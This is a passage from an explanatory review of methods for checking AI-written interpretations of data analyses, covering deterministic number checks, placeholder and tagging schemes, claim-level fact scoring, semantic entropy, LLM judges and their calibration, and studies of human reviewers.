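A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if the data varied and the analysis stayed the same, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. To estimate the m-value for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with supportive, opposed and neutral personas generate over 6,000 analyses for about $100, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The middle 95% of these ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (z = 2.9). The z-statistic works much like the t-statistic described earlier.

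One human team reported a very strong negative effect (z = −12.2). Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least that negative. Across all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked typical analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that the human teams used some sensible methods that the agents seldom tried, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods absent from the agents' collection.

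The spread of answers from AI analysts can leave out methods that human analysts commonly use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged them to fit a trend line.

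## Which errors can a program catch by comparing text with results?

A program adds up a column the same way every time, but a language model may not. One remedy for unstable or invented figures is therefore to have code compute every number and the model write only the words around them. The LangLasso study partly did this by giving the model precomputed statistics, but the model still typed out each number itself and could get one wrong. Once code has produced the results, a program can also check the text against them.

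*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides checking in the same way, giving each question about a manuscript to the method that can settle it with the least effort. A program checks whether the counts in the prose match the source data and the output of the analysis. A person or a model judges whether the manuscript's authors are candid about a limitation. If a program finds an error, the writing process stops, because later stages would otherwise treat the error as correct.

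The researchers planted 27 defects in test files. Their programs found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean versions, while a model with one general prompt found 11. The comparison favours the programs because the researchers built them for recurring defects of this sort. Many of the defects the model missed also involved analysis code, reference lists and matters of style that did not show in the prose. Still, a program gives the same result on every run, and anyone can rerun it.

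### Filling in the numbers afterwards

An early way to tie text to data was to stop the model from writing the numbers at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave a model data as a list of named fields and had it write a placeholder wherever a value belonged. A program then replaced each placeholder with the value in that field. For the shop, a draft might look like this:

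> Cluster B has {B.customers} customers, who spend {B.mean_spending} on average.

The program would turn this into "Cluster B has 300 customers, who spend 410 on average." A placeholder can also contain a calculation, such as the number of customers in B divided by the total. Each number keeps its link to the data, so a reader can hover over it to see where it came from.

Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in 20 summaries of basketball games. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, over 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field for the sentence. The researchers also tried a program that added the links afterwards by searching the finished text for each value in the data. Only 35% and 46% of those links were right, probably because the same small numbers appear many times in basketball statistics.

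Some placeholders named a field that did not exist, so the program printed "undefined". This affected at most 4% of texts in any main test. Such errors are easy to spot, unlike a plausible wrong number.

In a trial with 60 people, each participant checked four game summaries, two of which had links from the numbers to the table. Some summaries contained a planted error, in which a placeholder pointed to a wrong value within 2 of the right one. The links cut checking time by 20% on average, but people caught errors about as often with the links as without them.

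Placeholders prevent errors only in the values they fill in. A program could correctly insert 41 into "Cluster C is the youngest group, with a mean age of {C.mean_age}", but the sentence would still be false if another cluster had a lower mean age.

### Tags and rounding rules

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model write the numbers but has a program check them before they reach the reader. The method has four steps:

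1. The software retrieves the data and gives each value a record with an identifier, what it measures, the country, the year and the unit.
2. The model writes each number inside a tag that contains the identifier.
3. A program looks up the record and compares the written number with the stored one.
4. The screen shows a mark beside a number that passes, a warning beside one that fails, and nothing beside a number without a tag.

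Whoever runs the system decides which of these rules to allow:

| Rule | A number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | Both numbers agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | 6 for 5.7, with no decimals |
| Alias | An approved scale word explains the difference | 5K for 5,000 |
| Tolerance | It falls within a set margin and the text includes a word like "about" | "about 6" for 5.7, with a margin of 0.5 |

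A rule that requires an exact match can flag correctly rounded figures. In a demonstration, the World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact rule produced a warning. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish their own rules, such as exact values for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

The rounding rule has a gap as written. It rounds both numbers, so with one decimal it would also accept 5.74, because 5.74 and 5.692 both round to 5.7. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a safer rule in their checker for papers by AI agents. If the text gives d decimals, a number matches when

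|stored value − written value| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

With two decimals the limit is 0.005, so 5.69 passes and 5.74 fails.

The program adds the mark, so a model can't fake it by typing a tick. Solatorio proves that every marked number matches a stored record under the chosen rule. He doesn't report how often models tag their numbers, and a correct number without a tag stays unmarked. He leaves derived figures such as the 61% for future work. The program checks the number against its record but ignores the rest of the sentence. If the model wrote the Philippines' tagged 5.7 in a sentence about Thailand, the program would still mark it.

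### Searching the sources for each number

Unlike placeholders and tags, which the model must insert as it writes, a numeric grounding score can be applied to finished text. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) use one in *Nomad* to evaluate a system that explores collections of documents and writes reports with citations. A program extracts every number from a report, converts it to a standard form (so that $1.5M becomes 1500000) and searches the cited sources for it. The score depends on where the number appears.

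| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, table row or list item | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or in the system's research notes | 0.5 |
| In another source in the section, if the sentence cites a source without it | 0.4 |
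| In another source in the report, if the sentence cites a source without it | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, but the cited source could not be opened | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

A report's score is the average over all numbers, multiplied by 100. Jia and colleagues scored 35 reports from each of three systems in each of four settings. The averages ranged from 60 to 68 for Nomad, from 65 to 78 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research and from 34 to 45 for GPT Researcher, an open-source tool.

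They also counted the share of numbers that were grounded at all, which was 76% to 84% for Nomad but only 22% to 33% for o3-deep-research. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 78, because if a third of a system's numbers earned full marks and the rest earned half a point, the average would be about 67. The mismatch may arise because the score weights every report equally, while the count gives more weight to reports with more numbers. The two measures rank the systems differently, so reporting only one of them can mislead.

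Finding a number in a source does not show that the source supports the sentence. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a report states that revenue grew 15% but cites a source in which the number of users grew 15%. The search would give this citation a perfect score, so Jia and colleagues have a language model judge the meaning separately.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who tested how often such searches accept misplaced numbers, built a program that also uses the words around each number. The program compares those words with the labels in the agent's result files, then repeats the comparison for up to ten decoys, which are slightly different values. It certifies a number only if the labels fit well and the true value scores higher than every decoy. For example, it certified one paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 because the files had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".

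Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications (92%), but the program certified only about 23% of the numbers that reported results. Annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. A person therefore needs to check each uncertified number, though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Checking ranks and directions

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, extended checking to statements about which factors matter most and in which direction they push the prediction. Their models used a table of SHAP attributions to explain individual predictions, such as whether a student would pass an exam. Each explanation covered the four most influential factors.

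For each factor in the explanation, a language model extracts its rank in importance, whether it pushed the prediction up or down, and its value if the text gives one. An ordinary program then compares these with the SHAP table. In one explanation, this check found the wrong value for how often a student went out (5 instead of 4), the wrong direction for weekend drinking, and two factors in the wrong order.

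The writing model then revised its text and the check ran again. He and Martens tried two kinds of feedback. One only named the error, for example that the factor "savings" had a wrong value. The other, from a rule-based critic, also gave the correction. All the models started from the same 100 explanations, written by an older DeepSeek model. The researchers chose this batch because it was the worst of four, with errors in about 30 explanations.

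| Model | Rank accuracy at the start | After one revision | After two | Still flagged, with corrections | Still flagged, error only named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 7 | 14 |

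The accuracy columns are for feedback with corrections, and the last two columns give the number of explanations out of 100. Directions and values were more accurate at first, and after two revisions all five models got at least 98% of them right. Claude and GPT-5 did better when the feedback only named the error, perhaps because they could find the right value in the SHAP table in the prompt. The other three models needed the correction.

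The starting accuracies differ because each model did its own extraction, even though the explanations were identical. Extraction errors also limited the improvement. When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, the check still flagged 27 explanations across the five models. They read these and judged 23 to be false alarms. Typically, the text listed the factors in the right order but described their effects as "slight" or "minor", and the extracting model ranked them differently.

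The researchers did not look for faulty explanations that the check had passed, because an earlier test of the method had found none. The check also treats a vague value such as "many" as correct. The reported accuracy therefore measures how often the extracting model detects a contradiction between the text and the table.

Editing for style undid much of the gain. He and Martens added an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better. After two revisions with Claude, 28 explanations had errors, compared with 9 without the style agent. With Mistral, 47 had errors, compared with 8. For a credit prediction, for example, the agent suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which changed their order. Some of these errors may be harmless, since a reader might not take the order as a ranking, but a check has to run after the last edit to catch them.

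The extracting model also recorded the reason the text gave for each factor's effect, but the comparison did not use it. For example, one explanation of a football prediction attributed a team's 22 fouls to poor discipline. The SHAP table has no information about discipline, but the check did not flag the claim.

### The shop's paragraph

How well a program catches errors depends heavily on the design of the check. The strictest version, which searches the table for every number in the text, misjudges all five sentences of the paragraph about the shop's customers. The paragraph's only numbers, 30% and 61%, are both correct, but the program flags them because neither is in the table. It passes the other four sentences, which are all false or unsupported, because they contain no numbers.

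A calculator could solve the first problem by trying combinations of numbers from the table, but a wrong percentage would then have a good chance of matching one of the results by accident. Dividing each of the table's nine figures by every larger one gives 29 different whole percentages. If the model had written that B accounts for 60% of spending, the program would find a match in 300 ÷ 500, which compares the sizes of clusters B and A. The 29 percentages don't include 30% or 61%, because calculating either one requires a total.

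It is better to make the model state its calculation, as a placeholder does. The program can then compute 300 ÷ 1,000 and 123,000 ÷ 202,000, and a reader can check whether these are the right quantities to divide.

A comparison parser turns the sentence "Cluster C is the youngest group" into a test of whether C has the lowest mean age, and the program finds that A does. Fixed rules can recognise words such as "youngest" and "highest", but less predictable wording may need a language model. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes this combination of model and program for clinical trial reports. The model matches the varied labels in tables to the concepts the program expects, and the program makes every numerical decision.

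| Sentence | Number search | Stated calculations and a comparison parser |
|---|---|---|
| B has 30% of customers and 61% of spending | Flags it wrongly | Pass it |
| C is the youngest group | Passes it wrongly | Flag it, because A is younger |
| B's customers are retired and prefer shops | Passes it wrongly | Have nothing to compare |
| Spending in C is falling | Passes it wrongly | Have nothing to compare |
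| Age drives spending | Passes it wrongly | Have nothing to compare |

A few more rules would help with the last two rows. The program could flag any word for a trend when the table has no dates. Nam and colleagues have a similar rule for conclusions that go beyond a study's design. In one demonstration, a draft claimed to predict patients' outcomes from a study that had measured them only once, and the check led to a correction. A rule that flags "drives" or "causes" would catch the sentence about age and spending, but it would also flag "we cannot tell whether age drives spending". Most claims without numbers need to be checked by a person or another model that can follow their meaning.

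### Errors that pass a number check

A program that only searches the results table for each number will miss a correct number attached to the wrong group. It would accept "Customers in A spend 410 on average" even if the 410 in the table belongs to another cluster. To catch this error, the program has to extract the cluster, column and value together and look up that one cell, much as He and Martens do for each factor. The extra work is worthwhile because misplaced numbers were far more common than invented ones in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

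**Wrong units.** The shop's table has no currency or time period, so "410 euros a month" matches it as well as "410 dollars a year". Nomad's standard form drops the currency sign. Solatorio's records have a separate field for the unit, but the tag in his sample prompt encloses only the number, with "USD" after it, so a wrong currency there would pass the check. A placeholder replaced by both the value and its unit avoids this problem if the data include the unit.

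**Omissions.** To catch an omission, a program needs a list of what the text should contain. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026), researchers removed critical information from assessment reports, and a program with formal rules for the required conditions detected every missing condition. The shop could likewise require every description to give the size of each cluster and both of its means. This works only for facts that someone knew in advance would matter. It would not have helped with the ScientistCrew paper, whose abstract left out its clearest result, because nobody could have listed that result before running the experiment.

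The checks above assume that the computed results are correct, so they miss errors in the results themselves. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a system for company reports that also checks the results. Before it publishes a figure, the system reruns the database query behind it and compares the two values. If they differ, it withholds that part of the report. This catches figures that were copied wrongly or are out of date, but readers cannot tell that anything is missing.

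Rerunning a faulty query gives the same faulty answer. The paper states that the check covers "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness". If the shop's query counted refunds as sales, for example, every figure would pass. Nam and colleagues' programs test whether the parts of a sample add up to the whole, which would reveal rows that went missing between the clustering and the table. But if the shop had never loaded one branch's customers, the three clusters would still add up to the 1,000 rows in the file. To find that mistake, someone would need a figure from outside the analysis, such as the number of customers in the billing system.

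## Can language models check interpretations?

A language model can compare the meaning of a sentence such as "Customers in B are retired" with the shop's table. But a language model also wrote the sentence, so how much the check catches depends heavily on how someone sets it up.

### Splitting a text into claims

Most paragraphs are partly right, so one verdict on a whole paragraph is of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring a text by its atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The method has three steps:

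1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a program finds relevant passages in a chosen source, and a language model decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts.

Min and colleagues developed the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. People first did the checking, at about $4 a biography. In biographies by the ChatGPT of early 2023, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so judging whole sentences would have been too coarse. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. An automated version came within 2% of the scores from human labels. The 2% applies to the total score, in which wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out.

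Newer models still vary widely on this measure. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) applied it to models including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. The sources supported 65% of Qwen3-32B's facts in biographies, 75% in answers on general topics, and 37% in answers about things real users had asked chatbots about.

Those rates measure factuality. To measure faithfulness, the shop would check the text against its own table. The five-sentence paragraph about its customers splits into seven facts, because the first sentence gives two percentages and the third describes B's customers as both retired and fond of shops. The table supports two of the seven, or 29%.

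Adding the true statements "A has 500 customers" and "C has 200 customers" would raise the score to four out of nine, or 44%, without correcting any errors. Because the score weights all facts equally and doesn't account for omissions, the list of unsupported claims is more useful to an analyst.

The method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for a person's birthplace but less so for a label like "budget shoppers". Splitting a sentence into separate facts can also lose a claim. The table may support both facts in "B spends more because its customers are older", that B spends more and that its customers are older, but a careless split would keep only those and drop the claim that age explains the spending.

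### Comparing repeated answers

An analyst who has no source to check against can still compare a model's answers with each other. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) based *SelfCheckGPT* on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, whereas invented details will vary. Their program has the model write one main text at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence in the main text, it then asks a language model whether each of the 20 other texts supports that sentence. It counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, then averages these values to score the sentence. A score near 1 suggests an invention.

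The researchers tested the program on 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, written by GPT-3. Human raters found inaccuracies in 73% of the sentences. The program's scores for whole passages correlated with the raters' scores at 0.78 when it used 20 extra texts and at 0.76 when it used four. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the researchers replaced the extra texts with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

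The computed results are always available as a reference for an interpretation, so checking claims against them should come first. Repeating the interpretation adds most where the results leave a choice open, such as what to name a cluster.

The method also counts an omission as a disagreement. Suppose only 2 of 20 descriptions of cluster B mention its share of customers. The other 18 do not support a sentence that gives the share, so the correct figure of 30% gets a score of 0.9, as if the model had made it up.

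### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group repeated answers by meaning before they measure disagreement, so that two wordings of the same name count as one. They ask the same question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then tests whether each answer implies an answer in an existing group and follows from it in turn. If both hold, the answer joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy depends only on the share p of answers in each group:

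SE = −Σ p ln p

If ten runs name cluster B "high spenders" seven times, "retirees" twice and "loyal customers" once, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| Names from ten runs | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| "High spenders" 7 times, "retirees" 2, "loyal customers" 1 | 0.80 |
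| "Retirees" 7 times, "high spenders" 2, "loyal customers" 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different names | 2.30 |
| "High spenders" 10 times | 0 |
| "Retirees" 10 times | 0 |

The first two rows show that entropy measures how much the answers disagree, without identifying which one is wrong.

The grouping rule treats two names as the same only if each implies the other. "Older big spenders" implies "big spenders", but not the reverse, so the two would count as different names. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998", and the entropy was high although the answers did not conflict.

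Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of question sets and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. These were open models such as Llama 2, which are now long out of date.

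Later results are mostly lower. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports between 0.657 and 0.778 with three small open models. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy reached 0.595 and simplified versions of SelfCheckGPT reached at most 0.579, which is little better than guessing. *BEACON*'s own detector, which combines 31 signals, reached 0.825 in its best run.

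### Mistakes that every run repeats

The main weakness of comparing runs is that it misses errors that every run repeats, as the last row of the table shows. Ten runs that all answer "retirees" have an entropy of 0, the same as ten that all answer "high spenders", although the shop's data has no column for employment. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

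Language models repeat the same mistake often enough to matter. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Models probably make such mistakes readily when they interpret data analyses, because the same misleading column name or familiar marketing type can influence every run.

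In long texts, one false statement can also make the next one look reliable, because the model's later words depend on it. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as first claims, so the method was weakest on the most common kind of unsupported claim.

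Li and colleagues trained models to vary their answers more. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, this raised the AUROC from 0.705 to as much as 0.759, but only someone who can retrain the model can use this method. *SAC3* (2023) proposes rewording the question and also asking a second model. In the paper's example, a model wrongly answered that 3691 was not prime because 7 and 19 divide it. The same model answered correctly when the question was reworded, and so did a second model.

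These remedies still compare answers only with other answers, so none of them checks a claim against the data.

### Questioning each claim separately

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, a method published in April 2026, address long texts that mix true and invented claims. They start from the observation that such a text rarely contradicts itself, because the model keeps its story consistent. Their method therefore takes each claim out of the story:

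1. The model writes five texts on the same subject at temperature 1.
2. It splits each text into claims and counts how many of the five texts support each claim.
3. It turns each claim into up to three short questions and answers each question several times in a new session, without the original text.
4. It estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. A contradiction lowers the confidence in that claim and, to a lesser extent, in the claims after it.

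Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the text were false. Three of the five texts supported the claim that he was an Irish architect, so it scored 0.60 when the texts were compared. In a new session, the model gave his profession as architect once and civil engineer twice, so the claim scored only 0.17 for agreement with these separate answers. The estimates are rough, since even the answer "architect" counted as half a contradiction.

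The method's AUROC averaged 0.864 on biographies across six models, compared with 0.833 for counting the texts that support a claim. On general topics, the averages were 0.740 and 0.723. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, the method scored 0.748 on biographies, no better than the 0.749 of an earlier method that used about a third fewer tokens. GPT-4o also labeled the claims correct or incorrect by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the results depend on an AI judge.

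The printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It calculates uncertainty by multiplying the share of supporting texts by the weight of the contradictions, so a claim that few texts support would look more certain. In Fan and colleagues' own example, less support makes a claim less certain. The published code is therefore a better starting point for anyone who wants to use the method.

An analyst who questions the shop's paragraph this way would have to include the table in the new session, because no model has been trained on data about these customers. The same model that wrote the sentence may then answer "no" to the question "Does the table show whether customers in B are retired?" In a separate session, the story it wrote earlier doesn't influence its answer.

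### Judges that flag everything

All these methods depend on a language model to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. A judge model can miss errors or raise false alarms, and FinVerBench, the test of financial statements from May 2026, measures both. Panda took the accounts of 43 large American companies and made copies in which one figure was wrong, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Each model received the same checklist of accounting relationships and judged 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with an error. The table gives the results for unrounded figures.

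| Judge | Errors found | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 52% | 0% |

The seven judges in the second-to-last row flagged every set of accounts. A test without clean cases would have given them a perfect score.

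Adding more judges and taking a majority vote would not have helped. GPT-4.1 and the seven judges that flagged everything make up eight of the fourteen, so the vote would have wrongly flagged at least 41 of the 43 clean sets. The seven came from four companies, so choosing a judge from a different company than the writer does not guarantee an independent opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than the rest. Its detection rate fell to the 79% mentioned earlier when Panda rounded the planted errors, because decimals had made some of them easy to spot, such as a figure of $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise use whole millions.

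Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless gaps rather than mistakes in arithmetic. In Cisco's accounts, for instance, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified accounts did not list.

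The checklist may have encouraged this, because it described some totals as simple sums. Only MiniMax M2.5 was also tested with other prompts, and it flagged everything with those too. The fixed-rule program had the same problem when Panda extended it from 15 relationships to 30. It found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

### What a judge needs to receive

A judge that gets only part of the results can reject a correct interpretation. With Cisco's accounts, if the shop gave a judge the rows for clusters A and B but left out C, the judge would calculate B's share of spending as 67% and reject the correct 61%. The judge therefore needs the complete table, the definition of each column and a note of anything left out.

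The judge also needs the option to answer that it cannot tell. In 119 of the cases that Panda generated, the altered figure did not appear in the accounts. Panda labelled these "not enough information" and left them out of the scores, because no judge could have detected the error.

To check an AI analyst's interpretation, a judge needs the code, its output and the log of everything the agent tried. An interpretation can match the final results even if the code left out a file, and a judge that reads only the report cannot discover analyses that the agent ran and discarded. The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues had all three kinds of record.

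A judge model that cannot see the logs may reward a report for describing checks that were never run. *DSArena* (2026), which compares how people and judge models rate data analyses, found that the models favour reports that state confidence intervals, diagnostic checks and limitations. People who had supplied the problem more often looked for the main findings and for clear charts and tables. Neither preference shows whether a report's claims are correct.

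### How closely judges agree with people

A language model acting as a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems, with five experts for each pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts had little consensus for the judge to match. With only 50 judgments, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

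For this reason, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a judge's agreement separately for cases on which people agree and cases on which they don't. For interpretations, the cases with a clear answer matter most, because a judge that misses a factual error such as "C is the youngest group" is no use even if it matches people's opinions about style.

Raw agreement can also flatter a judge when most claims are correct. If 90 of 100 claims are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

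κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that approves everything would agree with the human labels 90% of the time by chance alone, so its kappa is 0. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of humanitarian situation reports, set a threshold in advance for accepting judges, 0.7 agreement with human labels, but did not specify the measure. All four judges passed on raw agreement, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. One of the others matched 79 of 100 labels but had a kappa of 0.59. Gemini matched the labels less often on machine-written reports (88%) than on professional ones (94%).

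### Validating a judge before using its scores

Judges can disagree so much that the choice of judge changes a study's result, as it did when Kochelka and colleagues measured the effect of false inputs. An analyst should therefore test a judge on cases that people have labelled, taken from the same kind of interpretation that it will check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from these cases: the share of correct claims that the judge approves (q₁) and the share of wrong claims that it rejects (q₀). If the judge then approves a share p of new claims, the true share of correct claims is about

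(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge approves 80% of claims. In the labelled cases, it approved 95% of the correct claims and 40% of the wrong ones. The estimated share of correct claims is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the two rates are measured. If the labelled cases included ten wrong claims and the judge rejected six, one more or one fewer rejection would move the result to 77% or 67%. A judge that flags everything provides no information, and the formula then divides by zero because q₁ is 0 and q₀ is 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable as the denominator gets small, and advises reporting both rates with confidence intervals.

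The number of wrong claims among the labelled cases matters more than the total. If only one claim in fifty is wrong, 500 labelled claims contain about ten errors. An analyst can plant more errors, but they have to be as hard to spot as real ones, unlike Panda's stray decimals. It also helps to set some labelled cases aside while adjusting the judge's prompt, because a prompt tested on the cases it was tuned on will look better than it is.

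Panels of judges need even more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each extra judge may add information but also uses up some of the labelled cases available for calibration and validation.

People mislabel cases too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when they do, q₁ and q₀ measure agreement with the labellers rather than with the truth. The analyst can correct for this if the labellers' error rates are known. If two people label the same claims independently, with the table in front of them, their disagreements at least reveal doubtful cases.

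The rates are also specific to one combination of judge, prompt and writing model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises against assuming that the same rates apply to texts by different models, because a judge may detect one model's errors more easily than another's. Updating the judge can also change the rates. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved all 43 clean sets of accounts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model in the same series, approved none of them with the same prompt.

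## What does human review catch, and how much of it is needed?

Judge models have to be tested against human labels, and a person usually decides whether to release an interpretation, but people miss errors too. In a few studies, researchers have watched professionals check AI-generated analyses, and in others they have measured how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot.

### Seventeen minutes per answer

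*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 22 people who analyse data at a large software company. Most were program managers or software engineers, and over half said they were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. Each spent about 40 minutes of an hour-long session checking answers that OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an AI analyst, had given to questions about real datasets. The researchers presented the material as the work of an intern who was unsure whether the AI was right. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original table and the tables from intermediate steps.

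The reviewers made 52 checks, averaging about 17 minutes each, which is a long time for such short answers. One answer listed the five best-rated Nivea products but wrongly left out the brand "Nivea Men". Another gave the number of items bought in November and later returned, but the AI had counted units instead of distinct products.

Gu and colleagues do not give a detection rate, but their appendix records the steps in every check, including any point at which the participant noticed a possible problem. Counting those points gives a rough estimate of the rate.

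| AI's answer | Checks | Participant noticed a possible problem | Participant noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 39 | 28 (72%) | 11 (28%) |
| Correct | 13 | 6 (46%) | 7 (54%) |

Some of the 28 may have noticed the wrong thing, or suspected the real error but then dismissed it, so the share who found the actual error was probably below 72%. Participants also suspected nearly half of the correct answers, although further checking may have resolved many of those doubts.

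In some ways, participants had better conditions for catching errors than they would in an ordinary job. A practice task with an error in it had put them on their guard, and nobody hurried them. But they had never seen the data before, and the researchers had deliberately picked questions that the AI got wrong. With so few participants, 72% is only a rough estimate.

In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by working through what the AI had done. They mostly turned to the data after something looked odd. Reading the procedure exposed some mistakes, such as filters applied in the wrong order, but it could also mislead. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, ended up with the same misunderstanding as the AI, and approved the result because it matched. Another doubted an answer about flights until the AI's explanation reassured them.

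Quick checks can also mislead. A finance manager said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring. In that task, the AI had calculated the percentages across the wrong categories, but they still added up to 100 and the manager noticed no problem.

Outside knowledge worked better in some cases. One participant saw that *Jurassic World* was not a Bollywood film, and another thought 2,800 flights sounded like too many. Participants also found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a question about hotel rankings, for example, the AI stated its incorrect assumption that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. It is therefore worth having a model list its assumptions next to its interpretation.

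### Accepting a wrong answer

Other studies plant errors and measure how people respond to them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested steps that make users stop and think before they accept an AI's work. Participants judged AI-written plans and drafts for five projects, three of which contained planted errors, and were generally less accurate on those three. This would be expected if people lean towards accepting drafts, since accepting is the right answer when a draft is clean. A reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be high mainly because most claims are correct, as it can for a judge model that approves everything.

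*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants completed three tasks with a chatbot on one side of the screen and the source page on the other. They could also use a search engine. The researchers put plausible misinformation into the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced the final submissions. An organisation could test its own reviewers in the same way.

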